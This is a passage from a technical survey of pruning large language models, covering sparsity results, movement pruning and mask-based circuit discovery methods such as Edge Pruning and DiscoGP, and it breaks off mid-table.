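Removing weights gradually helps only at high sparsity. With the same amount of training, ETAPS reached a perplexity of 20.98 on Llama 2 7B at 90% sparsity when it removed weights gradually, compared with 34.17 when it removed them in one step. Using four steps achieved most of this improvement, with a perplexity of 22.04. At 50% sparsity, one step was slightly better. Both methods need training, since the gradual schedule without it gave a perplexity of 463.

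The next table shows perplexities for Llama 2 7B, which scores 5.47 before pruning. It also includes results for SparseGPT followed by ordinary retraining of the remaining weights.

| Method | Training tokens | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | 67 million | 13.20 | 26.97 | 38.91 | 55.94 |
| ETAPS | 67 million | 10.99 | 20.98 | 28.56 | 46.13 |
| BEST | 67 million | 12.58 | 18.84 | 24.34 | 41.05 |
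| SparseGPT, then retraining | 524 million | 7.74 | 13.41 | 18.75 | 35.53 |
| BEST | 524 million | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |

Much of the recent progress comes from more training. Plain SparseGPT followed by retraining on 524 million tokens, from a broader mix of text, beats all three newer methods when they use 67 million tokens. The computation is still modest by the standards of language models. BEST took about ten hours on four A100 graphics cards to reach 95% sparsity, while SparseGPT alone took 15 minutes on one.

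The results extend to other models. With BEST, Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity rose from 5.12 when dense to 6.71 at 70% sparsity and 10.08 at 90%. With ETAPS, Llama 2 70B had a perplexity of 11.69 at 90% sparsity, compared with 3.32 when dense.

Retraining also makes the choice of weights less important. At 70% sparsity, magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT left Llama 2 7B with perplexities of about 44,000, 70 and 26, respectively. Identical retraining brought these down to 7.72, 8.06 and 7.74, so magnitude pruning went from by far the worst method to marginally the best. A model can apparently perform about equally well with connections chosen by different rules, provided that those connections are retrained, so the surviving connections may not reveal how the dense model works.

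BEST ranks all the model's weights together, which gives each layer its own sparsity. On OPT-125M at 90% sparsity, this lowered perplexity only slightly, to 43.84 from the 44.49 obtained by ranking each matrix's weights separately. When Jang and colleagues ranked by magnitude instead, the shared ranking raised perplexity from 47.62 to 54.79. Typical weight size differs between kinds of matrix, so the shared magnitude ranking removed nearly all the weights from some of the matrices that attention heads use to copy information.

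### What perplexity hides

Even at 50% sparsity, perplexity can understate the damage from pruning. Sun and colleagues found that Wanda raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity from 5.12 to 6.42 and lowered its average on seven tasks from 59.7% to 56.2%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 52.1% to 39.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing.

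Jang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B-Base, pruned with BEST, on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions. Both tasks require the model to write its own answers.

| Measure | Dense | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.93 | 9.00 | 13.49 | 16.08 | 23.39 |
| Seven multiple-choice tasks | 65.1% | 57.8% | 44.8% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
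| GSM8K | 87.6% | 28.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| NQ-Open | 25.9% | 14.4% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

Arithmetic reasoning degrades first. At 70% sparsity, the model kept about a third of its GSM8K score and a little over half of its NQ-Open score, while its multiple-choice average fell by only seven points. In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate afterward, and the model has to calculate the pay for 45 hours. The 70%-sparse model correctly calculated $400 for the regular hours and an overtime rate of $12. It then added one hour of overtime pay instead of five, and answered $412 instead of $460. The 95%-sparse model only repeated fragments of the question.

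A likely reason for the gap is that perplexity tests each token separately, always after correct text. In a worked solution, the model has to build on its own earlier steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. *ReCal* (2026) describes a related problem in distillation, where the dense model may predict the same next tokens as the pruned model even after the pruned model's reasoning has failed.

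The multiple-choice averages also need care, because random guessing on those seven tasks would score about 36%. Llama 2 7B at 99% sparsity has a respectable-looking perplexity of 19.67 but averages only 37.8%. On RTE, a task with two possible answers, many of the heavily pruned models score exactly 52.71%, as would happen if they gave the same answer to every question. *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (2026) reports that large improvements in language modeling do not always bring proportionate gains in accuracy, because several tasks have already reached their floor.

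Structured pruning does similar damage at much lower rates. Removing MLP neurons that held 25% of Qwen3-8B's parameters cut its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 61.4% to 2.2%, according to *ReCal* figures reported in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026). Distillation from the dense model raised it to 41.7%. Part of the loss came from removing the wrong neurons, since measuring their importance on the dense model's own answers instead of on prompts raised accuracy to 25.7% before distillation and 48.5% after.

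Pruning also lowers scores on knowledge tests. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) removed 25% of Qwen3-4B's parameters, then finetuned the model with LoRA, a method that takes little compute, to recover performance. The model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test, still fell from 71.2% to 36.9%, while its score on WinoGrande, a test of everyday pronoun resolution, fell only from 70.5% to 63.6%.

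The main evaluations of SparseGPT, Wanda, ETAPS and BEST all use English text, so how pruning affects other languages is still an open question. There is reason to expect that it harms them more than English, because the calibration text is usually English and Wanda and SparseGPT favor keeping connections that are active on that text.

### How many connections remain

The residual stream of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 channels, so each MLP neuron in the dense model has 4,096 inputs. The table shows how many of these inputs remain at each sparsity. The last column is the cube of that number, which is how many routes a signal could take to one unit from three layers back in a simple stack of layers of this width.

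| Sparsity | Inputs per unit | Routes through three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,096 | 69 billion |
| 50% | 2,048 | 8.6 billion |
| 70% | 1,229 | 1.9 billion |
| 90% | 410 | 69 million |
| 99% | 41 | 69,000 |
| 99.9% | 4 | 64 |

These counts are exact for Wanda. For SparseGPT and BEST they are averages, and some units may keep far fewer inputs than others.

Engineers care about the share of weights removed, but someone trying to read the model cares about how many remain. Using software designed for sparse matrices, Jang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B at 95% sparsity needed 2.19 GB of memory instead of 13.6 GB and generated text 3.23 times as fast. At that sparsity, each unit still has about 205 weights. Even 99% sparsity leaves about 65 million weights across the whole model, which would take two years to inspect at one per second without a break.

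Someone trying to understand the model also can't safely ignore the weaker connections, which may matter little individually but which the model depends on collectively. Going from 70% to 90% sparsity removes two thirds of the remaining weights, roughly those that SparseGPT scores lowest. Without retraining, that step raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity from 28 to 1,369.

At 99.9% sparsity, a person could list a unit's four inputs and trace them back through several layers. Gao and colleagues reached that level with weight-sparse training. None of the pruning results above exceeds 99% sparsity, where the models have already lost nearly all the reasoning and factual recall that a reader might want to explain.

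## How does movement pruning learn which weights to keep?

Movement pruning removes weights from a pretrained model while finetuning it on one task, such as answering questions about a passage. It keeps the weights that finetuning pushes away from zero and removes those it pushes towards zero. The method is not one-shot, because choosing the weights takes several passes through the task's training data. The pruned model is useful only for that task.

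Sanh, Wolf and Rush proposed the method in *Movement Pruning* (2020) because magnitude pruning takes little account of the task. Most of a pretrained model's weights are already close to their final size before finetuning begins. *Compressing BERT* (2020) reports that finetuning changed which weights magnitude pruning would remove by less than 6% in BERT, a Google language model that reads a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next token.

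### The score

Movement pruning gives every weight W_ij a second trainable number, its score S_ij. The scores determine a mask M, whose entries are 1 for the weights that stay and 0 for the rest. Each output of a layer is then

a_i = Σ_j W_ij · M_ij · x_j

Training has to adjust the scores so that the model does better at the task, which is difficult because each mask entry jumps between 0 and 1. A small change in a score usually doesn't change the mask at all, so the true gradient is zero and gives the training algorithm nothing to follow. Sanh and colleagues use a workaround called the straight-through estimator. It computes the model's output with the real mask, but ignores the jump when computing gradients and treats M_ij as if it were S_ij:

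∂L/∂S_ij = ∂L/∂a_i · x_j · W_ij

Here L is the loss, the model's error on the task. The first two factors together are g_ij, the gradient for the weight itself, or the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the score adds up minus gradient times weight over all training steps t, multiplied by a learning rate α:

S_ij = −α · Σ_t g_ij(t) · W_ij(t)

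Suppose α is 1 and two weights start with equal scores.

| Weight | Gradient | Next update to the weight | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | Up, away from zero | +0.06 |
| −1.0 | −0.1 | Up, towards zero | −0.10 |

If only one of them can stay, movement pruning keeps the 0.3 weight and magnitude pruning keeps the −1.0 weight.

The change in score is also an estimate of how much the loss would rise without the weight. If the loss kept changing at its current rate as each weight moved to zero, deleting the 0.3 weight would raise it by 0.06, and deleting the −1.0 weight would lower it by 0.1. ETAPS ignores this difference in sign because it multiplies the sizes of weights and gradients, so it would score the two weights 0.06 and 0.1 and keep the −1.0 weight. Sanh and colleagues prove that when one connection overtakes another in score and replaces it, the training loss falls,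 provided that the loss is smooth and the weights change slowly. The proof fails if the scores are replaced by their absolute values.

A removed weight can come back because its score keeps changing. The weight itself receives no gradient while its mask is zero, but the score does, because the formula for the score's gradient does not contain the mask. The "movement" of a removed weight is only the direction in which the loss would push it if it were present.

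### Hard and soft versions, and L0 regularisation

Hard movement pruning keeps the highest-scoring weights, up to a set share of each matrix or of the whole model. That share shrinks during training on a cubic schedule like that of ETAPS and BEST.

Soft movement pruning keeps every weight whose score is above a fixed threshold. It also adds a penalty to the loss:

R(S) = λ · Σ_ij σ(S_ij), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

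The penalty pushes all the scores down, so a weight stays only if the task pushes its score up strongly enough. Each matrix can end up with its own sparsity. The total sparsity depends on λ, and finding a value that gives the desired total takes trial and error.

Both versions are close to an older method, L0 regularisation. The L0 norm of a set of weights is the number that are not zero. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count directly, so L0 regularisation makes the mask random and penalises the expected number of weights that remain. For each weight it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

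s̄ = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + S) / b)

M = min(1, max(0, (r − l) · s̄ + l))

where b is positive, l is below 0 and r is above 1. Stretching the range and then clipping it means that many mask entries are exactly 0 or 1, while the rest fall in between and have a usable gradient. That gradient is the one from movement pruning multiplied by (r − l)/b · s̄ · (1 − s̄), or by zero where the mask has been clipped. L0 regularisation therefore also adds up minus gradient times weight, but with random noise and a varying step size. Movement pruning drops both.

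### The BERT experiments

Sanh and colleagues tested the methods on BERT-base and measured sparsity over the roughly 85 million weights in its transformer layers. In SQuAD, the model finds the words in a passage that answer a question, and F1 measures how much those words overlap with the right answer. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for MNLI and QQP, all without distillation.

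| Task (dense score) | Sparsity | Magnitude | L0 | Hard movement | Soft movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (88.1) | 90% | 78.5 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| | 97% | 54.5 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 79.9 |
| MNLI (84.5) | 90% | 77.8 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| | 97% | 68.9 | 75.1 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| QQP (91.4) | 90% | 78.8 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| | 97% | 72.1 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 89.3 |

Movement pruning outperforms magnitude pruning only at high sparsity. *Pruning Pre-trained Language Models Without Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2022) reports experiments in which magnitude pruning did better on SQuAD and MNLI below about 75% sparsity.

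Distillation from the finetuned dense model raised nearly all the scores. With distillation, soft movement pruning reached 95% of BERT's performance on SQuAD and MNLI with about 5% of the weights. Magnitude pruning remained far behind, but its results depended heavily on how the model was trained. Kurtic and Alistarh (2022), in *GMP*, retuned magnitude pruning and compared it with the 2020 results at the same training length. All the scores below include distillation.

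| Task | Sparsity | Magnitude, 2020 | Magnitude, retuned | Soft movement, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 90% | 80.1 | 86.7 | 84.9 |
| | 97% | 59.6 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
| MNLI | 90% | 78.3 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| | 97% | 69.4 | 79.1 | 79.5 |
| QQP | 90% | 79.8 | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| | 97% | 72.4 | 89.7 | 89.1 |

Retuned magnitude pruning wins four of the six comparisons, so most of the gap in 2020 came from the training recipe rather than the score. *How to Prune Your Language Model* (Kurtic, Hoefler and Alistarh, 2023) measured the effect of individual changes on SQuAD at 97% sparsity. Removing 70% of the weights in the first step, which leaves more time to recover from the later, harder steps, raised F1 from 77.2 to 79.1. Making the dense model's predictions less confident before the pruned model imitates them raised F1 from 77.3 to 81.0.

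Kurtic and Alistarh stress that these results do not make magnitude the better criterion, because other methods could benefit from the same tuning. They confirmed this for oBERT, which uses the curvature of the loss. With three times as much training, oBERT scored 86.0 on SQuAD at 97% sparsity, retuned magnitude pruning scored 85.4, and oBERT with the new recipe scored 86.6.

### Larger models

Lagunas, Charlaix and colleagues (2021), in *Block Pruning For Faster Transformers*, gave one score to each block of weights, typically 32 × 32, so that ordinary hardware could skip the removed blocks. The method often removed whole attention heads, although the scores were not calculated by head. On a sentiment task, pruning only the attention layers left 54 of BERT-base's 144 heads, and accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.1%. They also pruned BERT-large to 18% of the 227 million weights in its transformer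 layers. The pruned model scored 90.2 on SQuAD, down from 93.2 but still above the unpruned BERT-base.

The method did less well on models that generate text. Santacroce, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters In The Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?*, used it to remove MLP neurons from GPT-2 and from the 125-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of GPT-Neo. The soft version, which was the best on BERT, was slow and hard to tune. With half the neurons removed from the smallest GPT-Neo, the soft version scored 63.8% on WikiSQL, where the model turns a question into a database query. Removing neurons at random during finetuning gave 64.3%, and the hard version gave 65.3%.

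On the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 90% of the neurons removed, the hard version scored 71.1% and random removal scored 68.6%, compared with 74.9% for the dense model. Distillation raised the pruned models' scores to 73.8% and 72.8%, narrowing the difference to one point.

The original method didn't spread to much larger models because it requires too much computing power. Lagunas and colleagues took about 12 hours to prune BERT-base for SQuAD, while ordinary finetuning took 45 minutes. Movement pruning also trains a score alongside every weight, so a model with 7 billion weights would have 14 billion trainable numbers. According to *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), learned masks are better at finding good subnetworks, but there was a shift towards methods that need only calibration data because finetuning large models takes so much computing power.

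Later methods kept the use of gradients during finetuning but score larger units or do less training:

- *LoRAPrune* (2023) estimates the importance of weights from the gradients of LoRA's small added matrices, avoiding the full model's gradients. It removes groups of weights, and can prune LLaMA-65B on a single graphics card.
- Sheared LLaMA, as *Small LLMs* (2026) describes it, learns masks over layers, attention heads and channels together with the model's weights.
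- *GradPruner* (2026) accumulates gradients during about the first 1% of finetuning and uses them to remove layers, in models with 1 billion to more than 10 billion parameters.

### What the surviving weights can tell a reader

Movement pruning keeps weights for their effect on one task, which makes it closer to circuit discovery than Wanda or SparseGPT is. The location of the remaining weights can suggest which parts of the model to study. When Sanh and colleagues ranked all of BERT's weights together, the lowest layers kept many more weights than the highest. Jiang and colleagues used a variant that trains only the mask. At 90% sparsity on MNLI, most attention heads kept about 1% of their weights or less, but a few in the ninth layer kept more than 60% of their query weights.

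Ordinary movement pruning changes the weights as well as selecting them, so a circuit that solves MNLI in the pruned model may have no counterpart in the pretrained model. Pretrained BERT has no output for MNLI's three possible answers until finetuning adds one. Finetuning works by making small changes to millions of weights at once, so the circuit may be new even though each weight stays close to its pretrained value.

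Freezing the weights solves only part of the problem, because a mask can also give a model a new ability. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) deleted fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights and left the rest unchanged. The model then solved problems it had previously failed in all 128 attempts.

A neuron's survival is weak evidence of what it did before finetuning, because GPT-Neo did almost as well with neurons chosen at random. The score is also summed over all of training, including steps when many other weights were still present, so it does not measure how much a weight matters in the finished network.

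Movement pruning scores each neuron separately, so it can keep two neurons that do the same thing, even though deleting one and doubling the other's output would have the same effect. Santacroce and colleagues found that hard movement pruning kept neurons with a large effect on the loss but did not select for distinct ones. Their method, GUM, adds a penalty for similar neurons. With distillation, GUM removed 75% of the MLP neurons in the smallest GPT-Neo model, and the pruned model scored 66.2% on WikiSQL, slightly above the dense model's 65.9%. Someone interpreting the GUM model would have fewer duplicate neurons to explain.

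In *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, Joniak and Aizawa (2022) used movement pruning to inspect a model. They froze BERT's weights and trained the pruning scores to make its representations of words such as "man" and "woman" unrelated to those of stereotyped occupations such as "doctor" and "nurse". They reasoned that if this succeeded after an attention head had been completely removed, that head must have contained bias. With 32 × 32 blocks, no head was completely removed, even when they also let the weights train. They took this as a sign that the bias is spread over several heads.

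Scoring whole heads instead of blocks changed that result, removing between 58 and 93 of the 144 heads. The pruned models also lost much of their general ability. With square blocks and frozen weights, their average on GLUE, a set of language tasks, fell from 79.3 to between 62 and 68, and most did little better than chance at judging whether sentences are grammatical. Removing weights that carry the ordinary meanings of words could satisfy the same objective, so a weight's removal does not show that it stored bias in particular.

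## How are masks used to find the circuit for one task?

Pruning with masks can also isolate the smallest part of a model that still produces one behaviour, such as completing the IOI sentences about Mary and John. This is called circuit discovery, and it leaves the trained weights unchanged.

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand. Testing every possible circuit is infeasible because GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, which gives 2^156 (about 10^47) candidates even if the search only keeps or drops whole components. Mask learning instead searches for the circuit with gradient descent.

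### Learning a mask

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every item that the search may remove (a weight, a neuron or a connection) a trainable number called a logit, l. This is unrelated to the logits that a model computes for tokens. A high value means that the item will probably stay.
2. At each training step, combine the logits with random noise to draw a mask value for each item.
3. Run the frozen model with the mask applied and compute a loss, which is the error on the task plus a penalty for the size of the circuit.
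4. Adjust the logits, and nothing else in the model, to lower the loss.
5. When training ends, fix every mask value at 0 or 1.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, use a Gumbel-sigmoid sample for step 2 of their method, DiscoGP. For each item they draw two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, between 0 and 1 and compute

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

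m = 1 if s > 0.5, otherwise 0

where m is the mask value, τ is a positive constant called the temperature, and σ is the S-shaped function from soft movement pruning. The noise follows a distribution that makes the chance of keeping an item exactly σ(l). An item with a logit of 2 is present in 88% of draws, one with a logit of 0 in half of them, and one with a logit of −4 in about 2%. The sum of σ(l) over all items is therefore the expected size of the circuit, which gradient descent can reduce smoothly.

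To compute gradients, DiscoGP treats m as if it were s, using the same straight-through estimator as movement pruning. The slope of s is s(1 − s)/τ, which is largest when s is 0.5 and almost zero when s is close to 0 or 1.

The noise changes at every step, so training tests each item alongside many different selections of the others. A method that scores each item once, in the full model, misses these interactions between items.

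Most of the other methods below sample their masks from the hard-concrete distribution used in L0 regularisation. With the usual settings, an item with a logit of 0 gets a mask value of exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and a value in between in the rest. Rounding the in-between values at the end of training can change what the circuit does.

### Masking weights: subnetwork probing

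Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used masks to improve on probing, a common way to test what information a model encodes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. If it predicts a word's part of speech accurately, the model may have already computed the part of speech, or the probe may have learned the task itself. Cao and colleagues instead searched BERT for a subnetwork that does the task, adding only a simple output layer. Their masks set weights to zero, either singly or in groups. In the main results, each mask covers one neuron's 768 weights.

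As a control, they repeated the search on copies of BERT with random weights, where a good probe should find little. The table compares masks with an ordinary probe that has one hidden layer. "Random layers" means that the transformer layers are random but the initial token vectors keep their trained values.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random layers | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
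| Part of speech | Masks | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Ordinary probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical structure | Masks | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Ordinary probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places and so on | Masks | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Ordinary probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Masks scored higher on the trained model in all three tasks and lower on the fully random model in two, most clearly for names. We can learn little about BERT's layers from the part-of-speech result, since random layers did nearly as well. Many words have only one usual part of speech, which the token vectors alone can reveal.

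The search still reached high accuracy on parts of speech and grammatical structure when the mask had only one bit for each of 72 whole matrices. By contrast, the ordinary probe's accuracy had already dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. The surviving weights for parts of speech were in the lowest layers, followed by those for grammatical structure and then names. In the random model, they were spread evenly.

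Training a mask can produce fairly high accuracy even on a random network. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied DiscoGP to Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model, to find a circuit that tells 15 vowels apart. The unmasked model with a trained output layer scored 55.3%. A circuit with 3.1% of the weights scored 85.6%, while masks on a completely random network reached 74.3%. Wei and colleagues take the gap between the two circuits as evidence that pretraining left usable structure in the model. But the masked random network also beat the unmasked pretrained model, so much of the circuit's accuracy could come from the choice of mask.

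### Masking connections: Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues mask the connections between components rather than the components themselves. The nodes of their graph are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each component to every later component that receives its output through the residual stream. Each head has separate incoming edges for its query, key and value. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges in this graph.

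An edge is not a weight that the program can set to zero. In an ordinary transformer, every component in a layer reads the same residual stream. Edge Pruning stores each component's output separately and builds a different sum for each reader:

y_i = f_i( Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ] )

Here f_i is the component that reads, y_j is the output of an earlier component j, and z_ji is the mask on the edge between them. ỹ_j is the output of component j on a corrupted prompt, a slightly changed version of the original that calls for a different answer. In IOI, the corrupted prompt has other names. When the mask is 0, component i receives a realistic signal from component j that contains the wrong information.

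The loss measures how much the circuit's predictions differ from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It doesn't use the correct answers, so a circuit with a low loss should also reproduce the model's mistakes.

Edge Pruning controls the circuit's size by setting a target for the share of edges removed and raising it during training. The penalty's strength also adjusts during training to keep the circuit close to the target. Runs usually settle slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting the target above 100%. They also had to add a mask for each component's whole output, because the search had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone.

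#### Tests on GPT-2

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with two earlier automatic methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, then keeps the highest-scoring ones. The table shows results on IOI, with 30 sentence templates and 96.6% of the edges removed. Choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of about 0.69.

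| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning with 98.8% of the edges removed (roughly 390 left) matched ACDC with 96.8% removed (about 1,040 left). It also did considerably better than ACDC on a task in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year.

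On easier tasks, such as IOI with a single template or choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, Edge Pruning was only slightly more faithful than the older methods, and only at high sparsity. EAP is also far faster on small datasets. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* combines the two approaches, using attribution patching to pick out a promising part of the graph and then pruning edges within it. This was 46% faster than the baseline methods, with no loss of faithfulness.

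#### Recovering a known circuit

The correct circuit in a trained model isn't known, so Bhaskar and colleagues also used Tracr, a program that compiles human-written code into a small transformer whose circuit is known in advance. Edge Pruning exactly recovered the circuits of two such models, a two-layer one that calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are x's and a three-layer one that reverses a list.

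This shows that the search can find the right answer when there is a clear one. The test is easy because a compiled model is tiny and each of its parts does a planned job. Even so, the size penalty for the list-reversing model at first easily came out too weak or too strong. Training for 6,000 steps instead of 720 fixed this.

#### CodeLlama-13B

In the largest test, CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, had to label expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)" true or false. Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit using an instruction as the prompt and another using three solved examples.

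| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The circuits leave out 99.97% and 99.96% of the model's edges. Each comes within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find it. The 653 edges they share score well above the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt partly in the same way. However, accuracy overstates how closely the circuits match the full model. Each circuit gives the same answer as the full model on only about 90% of its own prompts, even though each question has just two possible answers.

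Bhaskar and colleagues warn that such circuits are still hard to interpret, and they could make sense of only a small region. In that region, a head in layer 8 attends from "and" or "or" to the value just before it. A head in layer 10 attends from the next value back to the "and" or "or" and reads what the layer 8 head wrote there. Together the two heads may work out the value of the expression, but Bhaskar and colleagues have not tested this conjecture by intervening on the heads. They also warn that a circuit can misrepresent how the model computes its outputs even when the circuit's own outputs match them perfectly.

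The search was expensive too, taking about 35 hours on 32 H100 graphics cards for each circuit.

### Masking weights and connections together: DiscoGP

An edge circuit contains whole attention heads and MLP layers, with all their weights. Weight masks have the opposite limitation. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the DiscoGP paper, masks that kept only 1.87% of GPT-2 small's weights on IOI still left 93.6% of the nodes in use. A component drops out only when the mask has removed all its weights. DiscoGP therefore learns both kinds of mask, and its loss has three parts:

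L = L_fidelity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse

- **Fidelity** is the negative log-probability that the circuit gives to the full model's answer.
- **Completeness** concerns the rest of the model, with the circuit removed. It is lowest when the rest gives every candidate answer the same probability.
- **Sparsity** is the expected share of weights kept plus the expected share of edges kept.

The completeness term addresses a problem that Wang and colleagues found in IOI, where backup heads take over when the name movers are missing. A search that rewards only accuracy and small size can leave the backups out of the circuit, and the rest of the model could then still do the task. The completeness term penalizes this. But it does not guarantee that everything in the circuit is specific to the task, because removing a few weights that the model needs for all text would also reduce the rest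 of the model to chance accuracy.

Yu and colleagues replace the signals of removed edges with zero because they want a circuit that works alone. They object that using averages or signals from corrupted prompts instead leaves too much information in place. On IOI, an edge's signal from a corrupted prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the original, compared with 0.597 for a signal from an unrelated sentence. This supports their objection less than it seems to, because a corrupted IOI prompt is designed to differ from the original only in the names. The signals should therefore be nearly identical, and the small difference between them is the part that matters for the task.

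The next table gives accuracy for GPT-2 small under zero ablation, with the share of weights or edges kept in brackets. In the gender task, the model has to continue "Katherine can't help" with "herself", not "himself". In the irregular noun task, it has to continue "Laurie hasn't lifted those" with "cacti", not "cactus". The facts come from 12 relations, such as countries and their capitals.

| Task | Edge masks only | Weight masks only | DiscoGP | Rest of model after DiscoGP |
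|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender agreement | 88.4% (6.62% of edges) | 97.1% (3.01% of weights) | 98.5% (1.58% of weights, 3.88% of edges) | 49.9% |
| Irregular nouns | 67.1% (2.46%) | 94.3% (0.26%) | 95.8% (0.24%, 1.68%) | 47.2% |
| IOI | 100% (2.97%) | 98.4% (1.87%) | 100% (1.79%, 2.03%) | 49.2% |
| Facts, training prompts | 90.4% (2.97%) | 91.8% (2.83%) | 93.1% (2.77%, 2.91%) | 0.6% |

ACDC and EAP scored 51.6% and 58.3% on IOI in this comparison, where guessing gives 50%. Neither method looks for a circuit that can run with the rest of the model set to zero, so the test does not suit them.

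DiscoGP's circuits for facts are less accurate on new prompts. They average only about 78% on facts they did not see during the search, while the full model answers all the prompts in this test correctly. For the relation between a capital and its country, accuracy falls from 94.6% to 57.7%. Yu and colleagues expected such a gap because a model stores facts in more scattered places than a grammatical rule. The circuit for capitals is therefore partly specific to the capitals in the training set.

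If the weights in DiscoGP's IOI circuit were spread evenly, each MLP neuron would keep about 14 of its 768 inputs. A person could inspect 14 inputs for one neuron, but the whole circuit would still contain roughly 1.5 million weights.

DiscoGP's circuits also work when combined. When Yu and colleagues merged the masks for two grammatical tasks, the merged circuit scored between 80% and 100% on each. Circuits for similar tasks can still use mostly different weights. Those for gender agreement and number agreement ("herself" or "themselves") shared 18% of their combined edges but only 0.9% of their combined weights.

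*All Circuits Lead to Rome (2026)* goes back to masking only edges, without DiscoGP's weight masks, because a graph of edges is easier to analyse theoretically and closer to what earlier methods such as ACDC produce.

### Masking nodes

A node mask removes a neuron, channel or head together with all its connections. Gao and colleagues use node masks to find circuits in both their weight-sparse models and ordinary dense models. They give each node a number between −1 and 1, and a step function keeps the node if that number is positive, with no random sampling during training. They set each removed node to its average value over the pretraining text. To compute gradients, they replace the slope of the step function with the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. The loss is the error on the task plus a constant times the number of nodes kept.

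After training, they search for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. On a choice between two tokens, that means giving the right one a probability of about 86%. They also rescale the circuit's outputs, because removing so many nodes leaves its confidence badly miscalibrated. The method depends heavily on its settings, so they tune these with 256 runs for each model and task. The method found much smaller circuits than choosing nodes by their gradients did, and a hard-concrete version did no better.

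The same mask applies to every prompt and token. It can show that a head matters for IOI, for example, but unlike Wang and colleagues' circuit, it can't show that the head acts at the second "John".

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) learns masks at several scales at once, from whole attention and MLP layers down to single neurons. Removing a layer also removes everything inside it. GPT-2 small needs 55,465 masks with this method, compared with roughly 85 million if every weight in its transformer layers had one. Like Edge Pruning, it replaces what it removes with values from a corrupted prompt.

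The table compares the two methods on GPT-2 small. "Years" is the task about the length of a war, and "pronouns" is the choice between "he" and "she". For Edge Pruning, Haider and colleagues counted a component as removed only if no working edge connected it to the circuit. The neuron column covers the first half of each MLP layer.

| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLP layers removed | MLP neurons removed | Accuracy | KL divergence |
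|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% | 0.169 |
| | Node masks | 76.4% | 50% | 73.6% | 95.8% | 0.466 |
| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.070 |
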